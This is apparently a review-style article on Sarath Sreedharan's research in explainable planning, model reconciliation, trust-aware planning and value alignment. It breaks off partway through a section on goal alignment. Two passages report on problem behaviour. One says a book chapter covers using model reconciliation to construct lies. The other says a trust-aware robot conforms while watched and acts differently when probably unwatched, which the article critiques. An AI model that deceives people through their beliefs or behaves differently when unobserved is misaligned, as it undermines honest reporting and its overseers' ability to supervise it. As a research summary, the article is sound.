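# Sarath Sreedharan on explicable planning, human-aware AI and value alignment

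## Explaining a plan to someone with a different picture of the task, 2017–2022

Sarath Sreedharan is a computer scientist who works on human-aware AI, the design of agents that model what their users believe about them and use that model when deciding what to do or say. He earned his PhD at Arizona State University, where he wrote most of his early papers with the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati. According to the biography for his talk *Human-Aware AI*, his dissertation won a 2022 Dean's Dissertation Award from the university's engineering schools and an honourable mention for the 2023 dissertation award of ICAPS, a leading planning conference. He is now an assistant professor at Colorado State University, whose *Current Computer Science Faculty and Staff* lists planning, reinforcement learning and explainable AI among his interests. He is the lead author of a monograph on human-aware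 AI, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), and has done nearly all of this work with collaborators.

Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out courses of action in advance. A classical planning problem consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before an agent can take it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

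When actions have uncertain outcomes, a fixed sequence of actions is not enough. Researchers then usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state and a numerical reward. The solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state to maximize the expected total reward. Sreedharan's work on explanation mostly uses classical planning, but much of his later work needs MDPs.

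This work is based on two models. The agent's model, M^R (R for robot), is what the agent believes about the task: the starting state, the possible actions, their effects and costs, and the goal. The user's model of the agent, M^H, is what the user believes about the same things. In practice the agent has only an estimate of M^H. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati concede in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2021) that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head", PDDL being the standard language for writing planning problems.

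A plan that is sensible in M^R can baffle a user for several reasons. The user may have false or missing beliefs about the task, or may have the facts right but be unable to work out the best plan from them, since planning is hard. The agent may also represent the task in terms that mean nothing to the user, such as the pixels of a screen or the activations of a neural network.

### What the user does not know

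Earlier planning systems justified a plan using the planner's own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this a soliloquy. It may serve an expert who is debugging the planner and already shares its model, but not an ordinary user. Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Asked to carry a block across a room, the robot picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. A user who doesn't know about the toppling risk sees the tuck as a pointless extra step. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look right.

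The paper's name for this is model reconciliation. Let π* be the plan that is optimal in M^R. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. The need for an explanation arises when C(π*, M^H) is greater than C*(M^H), that is, when the user can see something better. A complete explanation is a set of changes E to the user's model such that

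C(π*, M^H + E) = C*(M^H + E).

Every change in an explanation E must bring the human's model of the task, M^H, into line with the robot's model, M^R. E therefore can't include anything that M^R contradicts, though M^R may itself be wrong. A complete explanation must also make the robot's plan optimal in the updated human model, which shows that no alternative plan is better. The 2017 definition also allows partial explanations, which only bring the plan closer to optimal in that model.

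Explaining every difference between the agent's model and the user's could take very long, so Sreedharan and his co-authors look for the smallest complete explanation. But that explanation may stop justifying the plan once the user learns more about the task. Suppose an agent can take one of three routes and picks B, which costs 5. The user thinks that A costs 3, but A is blocked. The user also thinks that rubble blocks C, which would otherwise cost 4. There is actually no rubble on C, but a locked door raises its cost to 7.

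| What the user has learned | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 5 | blocked | A |
| A is blocked | blocked | 5 | blocked | B |
| A is blocked, C has no rubble | blocked | 5 | 4 | C |
| A is blocked, C is locked | blocked | 5 | blocked | B |
| All three facts | blocked | 5 | 7 | B |

"A is blocked" is the smallest complete explanation. But if the user then walks past C and sees that the rubble is gone, C looks better than B and the agent's choice looks foolish again. Adding "C is locked" prevents this, because B stays the best route whether or not the user learns that the rubble is gone. The paper calls such an explanation monotonic, meaning that no further true fact about the agent's model can undo it.

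The search for the smallest explanation goes through models as a planner goes through states. It begins at M^H and changes one fact at a time towards M^R, running a planner on each intermediate model, and stops at the first one where π* is optimal. In the example it stops after one step. The search for a lasting explanation begins at M^R and withdraws true facts, looking for the largest set that can safely go unmentioned. The facts that remain are the explanation. In the example, only the missing rubble can be left out. If withdrawing a set of facts makes π* no longer optimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. The smallest explanation need not be part of a lasting one. For Fetch, the lasting explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it, which leaves out the original fact about the tucked arm.

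How much an explanation can leave out depends on the task. In block-stacking problems where the user's model had ten errors, the smallest explanations contained two or three facts and the lasting ones three to five. In delivery problems with five errors, both kinds needed four or five facts, so there was almost nothing to leave out. Computing time is a worse problem. Finding the smallest explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three errors in the block-stacking model, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with quicker checks, such as whether the plan works and whether each action contributes something, but it can stop too early. In two of the four delivery problems, it returned three facts when a complete explanation needed five.

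A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) proves that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This class sits above the better-known NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here, even checking a proposed explanation is hard, because every shorter plan must fail under the changes it makes.

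Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people find such explanations natural in an empirical follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018). They used a mock search-and-rescue task in which a robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map and its human commander has an old one. In the first study, participants played the robot and explained twelve plans by annotating the commander's map. The 12 people told only to show that the plan was correct and optimal mostly gave every difference between the maps. Another 10 people, told also to use as little information as they could, mostly gave the smallest complete explanations. So people do explain plans in this way, but they seem to keep the explanations short because they are told to. Participants in both groups were also surer that the map changes were necessary than that they were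 sufficient, and many added written comments, some of which compared the costs of different routes.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the participants were few and young, the models differed only in the map, and the experimenters had drawn the commander's map themselves and so knew exactly what was on it. The robot could also have avoided explaining by choosing an explicable plan, one close to what the commander expected, but on these maps such plans had an average cost of 16, against 5.5 for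 the robot's own best plans.

Two results suggest that what people want from an explanation depends on more than the facts of the task. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey that Sreedharan co-wrote, notes that users value some explanations above others that are equivalent in theory. Sreedharan and colleagues report a preference for explanations about what actions do. When the plan was already optimal on their own map, participants in the 2018 study still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the fact that people are not optimal planners.

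### Why not this other plan?

That second point undercuts the 2017 paper's assumption that the user has as much computing power as the planner. The paper needed this assumption because making π* optimal in the user's model satisfies only a user who can work out that it is optimal. The 2021 version suggests loosening the optimality requirement by accepting any plan within some margin of the best. Another option is to let the user name the alternative. Tim Miller's review of the social-science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people ask only for contrastive explanations (why this and not that?) and that complete ones are too much of a burden. The alternative a person has in mind is called a foil. Refuting one foil is much easier for the user to follow than ruling out every possible plan, because the user only has to see where that one goes wrong.

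Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, consider a rover on Mars that drives to its lander to recharge before sampling a rock. A mission controller asks why it does not go straight to the rock. The rover recharges first because sampling needs a battery above 75 per cent. The controller's picture of the rover has no errors but leaves out the battery.

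The method treats such pictures as abstractions of M^R. Deleting a fact from M^R, along with every mention of it in the actions, gives a coarser model in which every plan that used to work still works and some that used to fail now seem possible. These models form a lattice, with M^R at the bottom and the most naive picture at the top. The agent does not know which model the user has, but the user's question helps narrow it down. Someone who proposes driving straight to the rock must have a model in which that would succeed, so the agent can discard the models in which it fails. It takes the most abstract model left and looks for the set of facts that takes the least effort to communicate and, once restored, makes the foil fail there. An explanation that works for a coarser model provably works for any finer one, so it will work for the user whichever of the remaining models they have.

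With several foils, each restored fact refutes some of them, and the task is to refute them all at the lowest total cost. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete, but a greedy method that repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil refuted has a guaranteed limit on how far its result can be from the optimum. On a rover benchmark with four foils, the best explanations made about 11 changes to the user's model on average, while restoring everything would have made about 193. The greedy method needed slightly more than 11 and took 49 seconds, compared with 204 for finding the best explanations.

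Sreedharan and his colleagues also ran the method on a real Fetch robot putting groceries away. The robot cannot get a sugar jar onto a high shelf, so it hands the jar to a person. A novice who asks why it does not finish the job learns that the shelf is out of reach. An expert who proposes a particular grip on the jar learns that the gripper would hit the table. The demonstration is persuasive, but the paper reports no user study, so we don't know whether novices and experts would welcome the levels of detail chosen for them. The method also assumes that the user's picture is incomplete but never wrong, which leaves out cases like the commander's old map.

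*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) addresses the same kind of question by changing the problem the planner has to solve, whereas model reconciliation changes what the user believes. A "why not" question adds a constraint to that problem. Model restriction seems better suited to a user who has the facts but cannot see what would follow from their own idea.

### Explaining in the user's words

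Both approaches assume that the agent has facts and actions a person could read. Many agents don't, and one trained by reinforcement learning may have only a simulator and a neural network. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) hold that such an agent should be able to explain its decisions in the user's vocabulary, but take no position on how it should reach them. They require only that one can sample from the agent's model by putting it in a state, trying an action and seeing what happens.

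The user supplies the vocabulary as a list of concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples of states where each does and does not hold. The system uses these examples to train a classifier for each concept. The user then proposes a foil, an alternative to the agent's plan. The running example comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must reach a key without touching a skull. The agent jumps over the skull at a total cost of 20, and the user asks why it does not walk left instead.

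Walking left fails, so the system looks for a missing precondition. Its candidates are all the concepts absent from the state where the move failed, including negated ones such as "no skull on the left". It takes random walks from states along the plan and the foil, and collects states where moving left works. If a candidate is absent from one of those states, the system concludes that moving left does not require it and rules it out. A remaining candidate becomes the explanation; here, that moving left requires no skull on the left. If none remain, the system reports that the user's vocabulary has no word for the reason.

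When the foil would work but costs too much, the system explains this by finding a lower bound on the cost of each step. To estimate a bound, it samples states where a given set of concepts holds and records the lowest cost observed for the action. This yields statements such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500". The system looks for bounds that use as few concepts as possible and add up to more than the cost of the agent's own plan.

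Classifiers make mistakes, so the full version keeps a probability for each candidate instead of ruling one out after a single observation. It updates the probability with every sample and drops the candidate if the probability falls below 0.01. In tests on four foils from *Montezuma's Revenge* and on two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the search found the right precondition or cost every time. The lowest probability it assigned to a correct answer was 0.51, for a concept so common that its presence was weak evidence. The researchers wrote the *Montezuma's Revenge* concepts themselves but collected the Sokoban concepts from 13 graduate students who had played the game. The classifiers averaged more than 99 per cent accuracy in each game, but they might be less accurate in a messier setting.

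In the first of two user studies, students compared these concept-based explanations with a shorter alternative that only pointed out the failing action or listed the cost of each step. Of 20 responses about preconditions, 19 favoured the concept-based explanation, as did 16 of 20 about costs, although the ratings for completeness were middling (3.5 and 3.2 out of 5). The second study is more informative because it measured what people could do after receiving an explanation. Participants played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, a rule nobody had told them. After each illegal move, one group saw the missing precondition. The other saw a saliency map, an image highlighting the parts of the screen that matter most to an agent's decision, and the switch was always within the highlighted area. The 23 people in the first group took an average of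 44 seconds and 36 steps to finish, while the 25 in the second took 134 seconds and 53 steps. Both differences were statistically significant.

### When the agent does not know what the user believes

The 2017 definition's strength is that it makes explanation depend on M^H. This is also its main weakness, because agents rarely have M^H. Its authors acknowledged this at the time but still assumed that the agent has M^H. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for robots that help people with motor impairments, arguing that users won't write out their whole mental model for a wheelchair.

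One approach is to explain the plan to several possible users at once. Sreedharan and colleagues mark each uncertain item in M^H, the user's model of the task, as something the user may or may not believe. With k such items there are 2^k possible models, and the aim is to find a single explanation that works in all of them. Checking each model separately would be impractical, but two extreme models can stand in for the rest. The strictest includes every doubtful precondition and no doubtful helpful effects, while the most permissive includes every doubtful helpful effect and no doubtful preconditions. If the agent's plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them. The most permissive model allows the most plans, so if it contains no better plan, neither does any other model. In one search-and-rescue example, four uncertain items give sixteen possible models of the commander's beliefs,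 and an explanation of three messages works for all sixteen. The same technique can explain a plan to a team whose members hold different beliefs.

The drawback is that such explanations tell people things they already know, which the authors think may annoy users and erode trust. They propose that the robot first ask what the user knows. For example, if the commander confirms knowing that a certain corridor has collapsed, the robot may have nothing left to explain. Someone must still list in advance what the user might be wrong about, and the expertise method needs a similar list of facts the user may be missing. *Bridging the Gap* avoids the need for a list by treating the user's model as empty, at the risk of explaining the obvious.

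Besch and colleagues' robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair, has a database of object types, a record of the objects it currently detects and a table of actions with any unmet preconditions. When a user asks why the robot cannot grasp the "greenish cup", a language model identifies the object and the action and looks for them in these records in turn. The point where the search fails is probably where the user and the robot disagree. The robot may have no such object type in its database, may not have detected this cup, or may have recorded that something else must happen first. The user's question takes the place of M^H because it reveals what the user expected. The user can also correct the robot's record by replying ("But the microwave is open!"), whereas in the original framework only the agent corrects the user.

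The researchers tested this on 40 recorded episodes, running each three times. The explanations were right in every case where the robot had failed to detect an object, and in 79 per cent of cases with an unmet precondition. Many of the errors came from odd labels in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet stored under its IKEA product name. Adding a short glossary raised the figure to 92 per cent. Suggested fixes were correct 78 per cent of the time. A language model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three measures.

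These scores measure agreement with reference answers, as judged by one of the authors and by the same language model that produced the explanations. No user study has tested the system yet. The system also attempts less than model reconciliation did in 2017. It explains why a single action is unavailable and leaves explaining why a whole plan is the best one to future work. It also relies on users to ask questions, so the language model has no information about a mistaken belief that never prompts one.

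## Behaving as the user expects, and trust over repeated tasks, 2017–2024

An agent whose plan would surprise its user can either explain the plan or choose one the user already expects. Yu Zhang, Sreedharan and several colleagues called such expected plans explicable in 2017, the year of the first paper on model reconciliation (explaining a plan by correcting the user's model of the agent). To choose an explicable plan, the agent uses M^H, the user's model of the agent, to predict which plans the user expects, and M^R, its own model, to determine which of them would work and at what cost. For instance, the Fetch robot could topple if it skipped tucking its arm, a step that puzzles its user.

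### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Explicable behaviour is close to what the user expects. Legible behaviour reveals something the user doesn't know about the agent, usually its goal, and does so early. Predictable behaviour lets a user who already knows the goal guess the next steps.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* gives formal versions of all three. Let Π^H be the set of plans the user expects, usually the optimal plans in M^H, and let D(π, π′) be the distance between two plans. An agent that wants to be explicable without ignoring its own costs looks for the plan π that minimizes

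C(π, M^R) + min f(D(π, π′)) over all π′ in Π^H,

where f is any function that grows with the distance. A plan's legibility score rises as fewer candidate models of the agent remain compatible with what the user has seen. The predictability score of a plan's first steps rises as fewer ways of finishing remain.

A robot's behaviour can be explicable without being predictable, or the reverse. Say a robot is crossing a grid towards a goal the user knows. If several routes are equally short, all of them are explicable, but only a first move that leaves a single short way to finish is predictable. If the robot instead takes a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall, the user may be able to guess the rest of the route once it has set off, but the route still won't make sense to someone who doesn't know about the arm.

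Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Explicability?* that researchers had been using terms such as "explicable", "legible" and "predictable" in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), which Sreedharan co-wrote, defines them in a single framework, in which the user updates probabilities while watching the agent. The user has one or more models of the agent in mind, plus a vague fallback hypothesis that something else is going on. Explicable behaviour keeps the user's confidence in M^H high relative to the fallback. Legible behaviour raises the probability of the models that share the agent's real goal. Predictable behaviour makes the agent's actual remaining steps probable given the steps so far.

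The simplest measure of the distance between two plans is the difference in their cost in M^H. Another is one minus the number of actions the plans share divided by the number that appear in either. Fetch's plan (pick up, tuck, move, put down) shares three of four actions with the expected plan (pick up, move, put down), so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. This measure ignores the order of the actions. A third measure compares the states the plans pass through, and a fourth compares the links by which one action makes the next possible. Since nobody knows which differences matter to a particular user, researchers can also ask people to score plans, then fit a regression that predicts the scores from the last three distances. If the agent has no M^H, people can label each action with the subgoal they think it serves. An action that nobody can label counts as inexplicable, and a model trained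 on the labels then guides the planner.

A planner can't build an explicable plan just by choosing a sensible action at each step, because later actions can make the whole plan more or less explicable. For example, a car that turns left into a parking space and stops has behaved as expected until it switches on its left indicator after parking. The search therefore has to continue after finding its first plan, up to a limit on plan cost.

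### Trading behaviour against explanation

Suppose the plan the user expects costs the agent 8 and the agent's best plan costs 5. If explaining the best plan costs less than 3, the agent should follow that plan and explain it. Otherwise it should do what the user expects. Now suppose the explanation costs 4, but a third plan costs 6 and needs an explanation costing only 1. The totals are 8 for the expected plan, 9 for the best plan and 7 for the compromise. An agent that considered only the first two plans would miss the one with the lowest total cost.

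Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that considers all three. It looks for a plan π and an explanation E that together minimize

|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R)),

subject to π being optimal in M^H once the user has heard E. Here |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, and the bracket is the extra cost of not following the agent's best plan. A designer who sets α high gets an agent that follows its best plan and explains it, while a low α produces an agent that conforms and says little.

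In their search-and-rescue demonstration, a commander expects a robot to use a passage that is now blocked. The robot can clear rubble from another corridor and report only that the expected passage is blocked. Its own best route requires no clearing, but the robot must then also report two newly opened passages. Even the most explicable plan needs some explanation here, because the commander's expected plan is impossible.

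The 27-person study described earlier also tested compromise plans, which had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one fact of explanation. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts, while the plans the commander expected had an average cost of 16 and needed none. Taking these averages at face value, the robot's best plan scores best when α is above 0.5, the compromise when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the expected plan below that. Although the compromises needed shorter explanations, participants asked for explanations of them about as often as of the robot's best plans, because both looked suboptimal on their maps. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, those who asked often and those who rarely did, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person. Their formula counts the agent's costs but not the user's effort in following a plan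 or an explanation.

Computing time is again a problem. On six test problems, the planner needed at most 45 seconds when the two models differed in two facts, but up to an hour and a half when they differed in ten. But it searches only once per problem and can reuse the results for any α. In later work, Sreedharan and others treated explanatory messages as actions within the plan, and called such plans self-explaining.

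In 2022, Sreedharan, Anagha Kulkarni and Kambhampati published *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, which brings together about five years of this work by their group at Arizona State. They argue that AI's most famous successes either worked far from people, like the Mars rovers, or defeated them, like the chess and Go programs, and that agents working alongside people need something like theory of mind, the human ability to model what others believe. The book starts with the three measures, presents planning methods for explicable and legible behaviour, and then turns to explanation. Later chapters drop the assumptions that the agent knows M^H and shares the user's vocabulary. One section considers redesigning the workspace so that the expected plan becomes practical, which makes most sense when the agent will repeat the task.

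M^H connects the book's topics, because an agent can conform to it, change it or exploit it. One chapter covers hiding goals from an adversary and using model reconciliation to construct lies, including lies that might benefit a human-robot team. Sreedharan and his coauthors want such agents to be designed for people's benefit, but the planning methods work just as well for manipulation.

### Spending trust

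So far the agent has planned each task without considering later ones. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), by Zahedi, Sreedharan, Mudit Verma and Kambhampati, considers a robot that performs a series of tasks under the same supervisor. Plans the supervisor expects are less efficient but build trust, and a supervisor who trusts the robot watches it less. The robot can then use more efficient plans that would have alarmed the supervisor earlier.

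They model this as a Markov decision process above the level of individual tasks. Its states are levels of trust, and each level comes with a task the robot knows in advance. The robot's three possible actions are to follow a perfectly explicable plan (with explanations if necessary), its own cheapest plan, or a compromise. At trust level i the supervisor watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. The chances of moving between levels are:

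| Plan | Trust rises one level | Trust stays the same | Trust falls one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly explicable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other | 1 − ω(i) | ω(i) × p | ω(i) × (1 − p) |

Here p is higher for plans closer to what the supervisor expects. Trust at the top level stays the same when it would otherwise rise. An unwatched robot gains trust whatever plan it follows, because the supervisor learns only that it reached the goal. If a watched robot follows a surprising plan, it risks losing trust, and the supervisor will probably stop it partway. The total cost is then the cost of the steps taken plus a penalty for not finishing.

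The researchers estimated ω from participants' choices in their experiment as 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23 for four levels of trust, from lowest to highest. If p is zero, as they assumed for the lowest-cost plans, a robot using such a plan has a 64 per cent chance of losing trust at the second level but only a 23 per cent chance at the top. The best policy therefore tends to use the plans people expect when trust is low and lowest-cost plans when it is high. In a simulated Mars mission, a rover that followed such a policy had an expected total cost of 179 from the lowest level of trust, against 416 if it always did what the astronaut expected.

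The experiment involved 79 people, nearly all of them students in computer science and engineering. Each supervised a robot for ten rounds, using maps that differed from the robot's own. In each round they could either watch the robot and stop it if they chose, or label images for an extra 100 points. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal, lost 200 if it failed and received 50 if they stopped it. After each round they rated their trust in the robot on a four-item questionnaire, and the rating determined the next task. The trust-aware robot followed expected plans at the two lower trust levels and its optimal plans at the two higher ones. Other groups had a robot that always followed expected plans, always followed its optimal plans or chose between them at random. The researchers excluded people who watched three rounds or fewer, since they had seen too little of the robot.

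The combined cost of the robot's plans and the supervisor's watching averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the robot that always did what people expected. Most of this gap comes from the map used for the highest level of trust, where the expected plan cost 500 and the lowest-cost plan 19. On the other three maps, expected plans cost between 8 and 17. Without the high-cost map, ten rounds of expected plans could hardly have cost more than 200 in total, even with constant watching. The experiment shows that the policy avoids a very high-cost plan once people trust the robot, but gives little evidence of how much it would reduce costs in ordinary work.

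The results on trust are more informative. In the final round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took its most efficient plan. Both differences were statistically significant, although a second test, of how trust changed over the ten rounds, fell just short of significance for the last robot (p = 0.096). Trust grew somewhat faster with the robot that always followed expected plans, but that difference was not significant either. With groups of about twenty people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

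### When is trust warranted?

The trust-aware robot builds trust by doing what the supervisor expects while someone is likely to be watching, then uses that trust to behave differently when probably nobody is. The basic model does not penalize the robot for being trusted more than it deserves. Zahedi and Sreedharan can omit such a penalty because they assume that the robot's model, M^R, is correct, in which case a lack of supervision leads to no disasters. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail, and propose giving the robot some doubt about its model, so that it assigns an unwatched plan a small chance of failing, with a heavy penalty and a rapid loss of trust. The robot might then stop short of seeking complete trust. But this helps only if someone has given the robot the right amount of doubt, because a robot that is wrongly confident in its model would go on encouraging its supervisor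 not to watch.

A possible answer begins with a definition of how much trust an agent deserves. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, originally titled *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust*, define trust relative to a "contract", a standard the user wants the agent's behaviour to meet. The user has several possible models of the agent in mind and gives each a probability. The more likely the user thinks it is that the agent will meet the contract, averaged over these models, the more they trust it. Trust is appropriate when this likelihood equals the agent's own probability of meeting the contract:

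Σ P(contract met | M) × P(M) = P(contract met | M^R),

where the sum runs over the models M that the user considers possible.

Suppose a user thinks a robot is equally likely to be a good model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time or a poor one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The user therefore estimates its chance of success, p, at 0.6. Relying on the robot gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 50 if it fails, while turning it down loses 5. Relying on it makes sense if 10p − 50(1 − p) is greater than −5, which requires p to be above 0.75, so the user declines. After a few tasks that go as expected, the user becomes 80 per cent sure that the robot is the good model. The estimate rises to 0.78, and the user starts to rely on it. If the robot's real chance of success is 0.6, the user now trusts it too much.

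This gives a trust-aware planner a point at which to stop building trust, which the original version lacks. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the formula takes the agent's chance of success from M^R. If M^R is wrong, the target is wrong, and a designer would have to check it against the agent's actual record. A user could also reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and then misjudge the agent on the next task.

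Zahedi and colleagues tested whether changing people's beliefs about a robot changes their trust as the framework predicts. They recruited 123 people online and divided them into six groups. Participants read about a robot, rated their trust in it, watched a video of it at work and then rated their trust again. Each video addressed whether the robot could do the task, whether it did the task sensibly or whether it was on the participant's side. For each of these three questions, one group saw a reassuring video and another saw a disappointing one.

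Trust rose after all the reassuring videos. It fell significantly when the robot failed to lift a heavy block, but the fall was not significant when the robot helped the rival of the participant's friend in a stacking contest. When the robot ignored a free block and moved two others out of the way to reach an identical one underneath, trust rose. That result fits poorly with *Trust-Aware Planning*, where a supervisor who watches a surprising plan never gains trust from it. One difference may be that these viewers could see the robot's clumsy method would work, whereas on three of the four maps in the earlier experiment, the robot's optimal plan looked impossible. None of the study's six hypotheses concerned whether people's trust was appropriate, so that part of the framework remains untested.

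### Who models whom

Trust, explanation and explicable behaviour all involve what the user believes about the agent. In a team, the user acts too, and the agent needs beliefs about the user. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, give each party three models:

| Model of | Held by the agent | Held by the user |
|---|---|---|
| The task as a whole | What the agent thinks the joint task requires | What the user thinks it requires |
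| Oneself | M^R | The user's view of their own abilities and goals |
| The other party | The agent's model of the user | M^H |

The true task is separate from all six, and neither party knows it completely. This matters because a person can learn what the agent believes without agreeing with it. For example, a commander may understand that the robot thinks a corridor is blocked and still think it is wrong.

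Zahedi and colleagues sort existing research by what the parties do with these models. In model communication, one party tries to change the other's model. The agent can do this to M^H openly, with an explanation, or by example, with legible movement. Assistance often means changing the user's view of the task, as when a decision-support system points out a constraint the user has overlooked. A person can also try to change the agent's model by correcting the agent or demonstrating something to it. In model following, a party accepts the other's model and acts accordingly. Examples include explicable planning and a robot that predicts where a person will walk and keeps out of the way.

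Trust affects whether communication works. A user who trusts the agent too little may take an explanation as proof that the agent has misunderstood the task, while one who trusts it too much may accept a false explanation. The authors found that most research allowed information to flow only one way, and they found no research on partnerships that last through many different tasks. Their scheme is more useful for finding such gaps than for predicting behaviour, because it doesn't specify how any of the models change.

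Two years later, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, asked how much of AI research fits this description. They call a system human-aware if its designers acknowledge that it will interact with people and consider modelling those people when designing it. A system still qualifies if its designers decide that no explicit model is needed. They add that a human-aware system isn't necessarily effective, and that the most reliable way to find out whether it is effective is to study people using it.

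The field was doing poorly by that standard. The authors searched four major AI conferences for papers from 2020 to 2023 on agents that plan around people, and narrowed 312 results down to 46. They cite eight of the 46 as having run user studies and eleven as drawing on social science. The count of eight may be too high, since the measures they report for one of those papers are errors in predicted movement. Most papers modelled what people know or want. Few modelled what people believe about the agent, which is the basis of nearly all of Sreedharan's work. The authors note that a search of robotics conferences might have given different results.

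Empirical work on users' beliefs is more common in research on human-computer interaction. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a conference workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) draw on a review of 88 empirical studies and report that understanding how a system works can improve people's performance, learning and satisfaction. Misunderstandings can be harmful. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read the files on a project's ignore list may send confidential data to another company.

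This research does not yet provide the M^H that Sreedharan's planners need. Some researchers interview users, while others ask them to predict what a system will do or to draw how it works. Sanchez and colleagues warn that these methods rest on different ideas of what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. They also say it is an open question how to capture a mental model that keeps changing as a person uses the system. A trust-aware robot would have to do this after every task.

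## Value alignment as a mismatch between what users expect and what agents do, 2022–2026

Explanation and explicable planning both assume that the user has given the agent the right goal and is only surprised by how the agent pursues it. Sreedharan dropped this assumption in 2022. A user chooses an objective by using M^H, their model of the agent, to predict what the agent will do with it. The agent then pursues the objective using M^R, its own model. If the two models differ, a sensible instruction can lead to an outcome the user did not want.

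In this work, value alignment means ensuring that an agent pursuing its stated objective also brings about what its user really wants. In *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI* (2022), Sreedharan and Kambhampati argued that most proposed solutions sidelined people or made unrealistic assumptions about how they interact with AI. They suggested extending the framework they had developed for explanation. In *Human-Aware AI* (2023), Sreedharan described alignment as the inverse of explanation. An agent explains itself by bringing the user's expectations into line with its plan, and aligns itself by working out what the user expected and trying to achieve that. Only the outcome has to match what the user expected, so an aligned plan may look nothing like the one the user had in mind, whereas an explicable plan has to resemble it.

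Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proposed two influential approaches that both treat the user's reward function as the unknown. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) is a game in which a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward from the person's actions, which gives the person a reason to choose actions that teach it. Inverse reward design (2017) starts from a reward function that a designer wrote for a particular environment. The robot uses this function as evidence to infer which true rewards would have made the designer's choice a good one there, and acts cautiously in new environments where those candidate rewards differ.

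Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, object that neither the 2016 game nor inverse reward design explicitly models the differences between what the user and the agent believe. (Malek Mechergui was Sreedharan's master's student.) The objection applies better to the game, because both of its players know how their actions affect the world. Inverse reward design already interprets a reward in light of the environment its designer imagined, which is part of what M^H does.

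### Completing the user's goal

*Goal Alignment*, first released in 2023, uses classical planning, where the user specifies a goal as a set of facts instead of a reward. People find goals easier to state than rewards, so any misalignment that remains must have a cause other than the difficulty of stating rewards. Let G^H be the goal the user states and G* everything the user wants, including G^H. The stated goal is misaligned if at least one plan that works in M^R achieves G^H but not all of G*, even if the agent would never choose that plan.

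Suppose a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea leaves but hasn't said so, and the nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor. The user also suggests a plan: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan, but the plan is still evidence of what the user wants. The robot simulates it in M^H and looks at the final state, S. In that state the tea is made from good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard and the robot has used it. If the user believes the plan would deliver everything they want, then

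G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ S.

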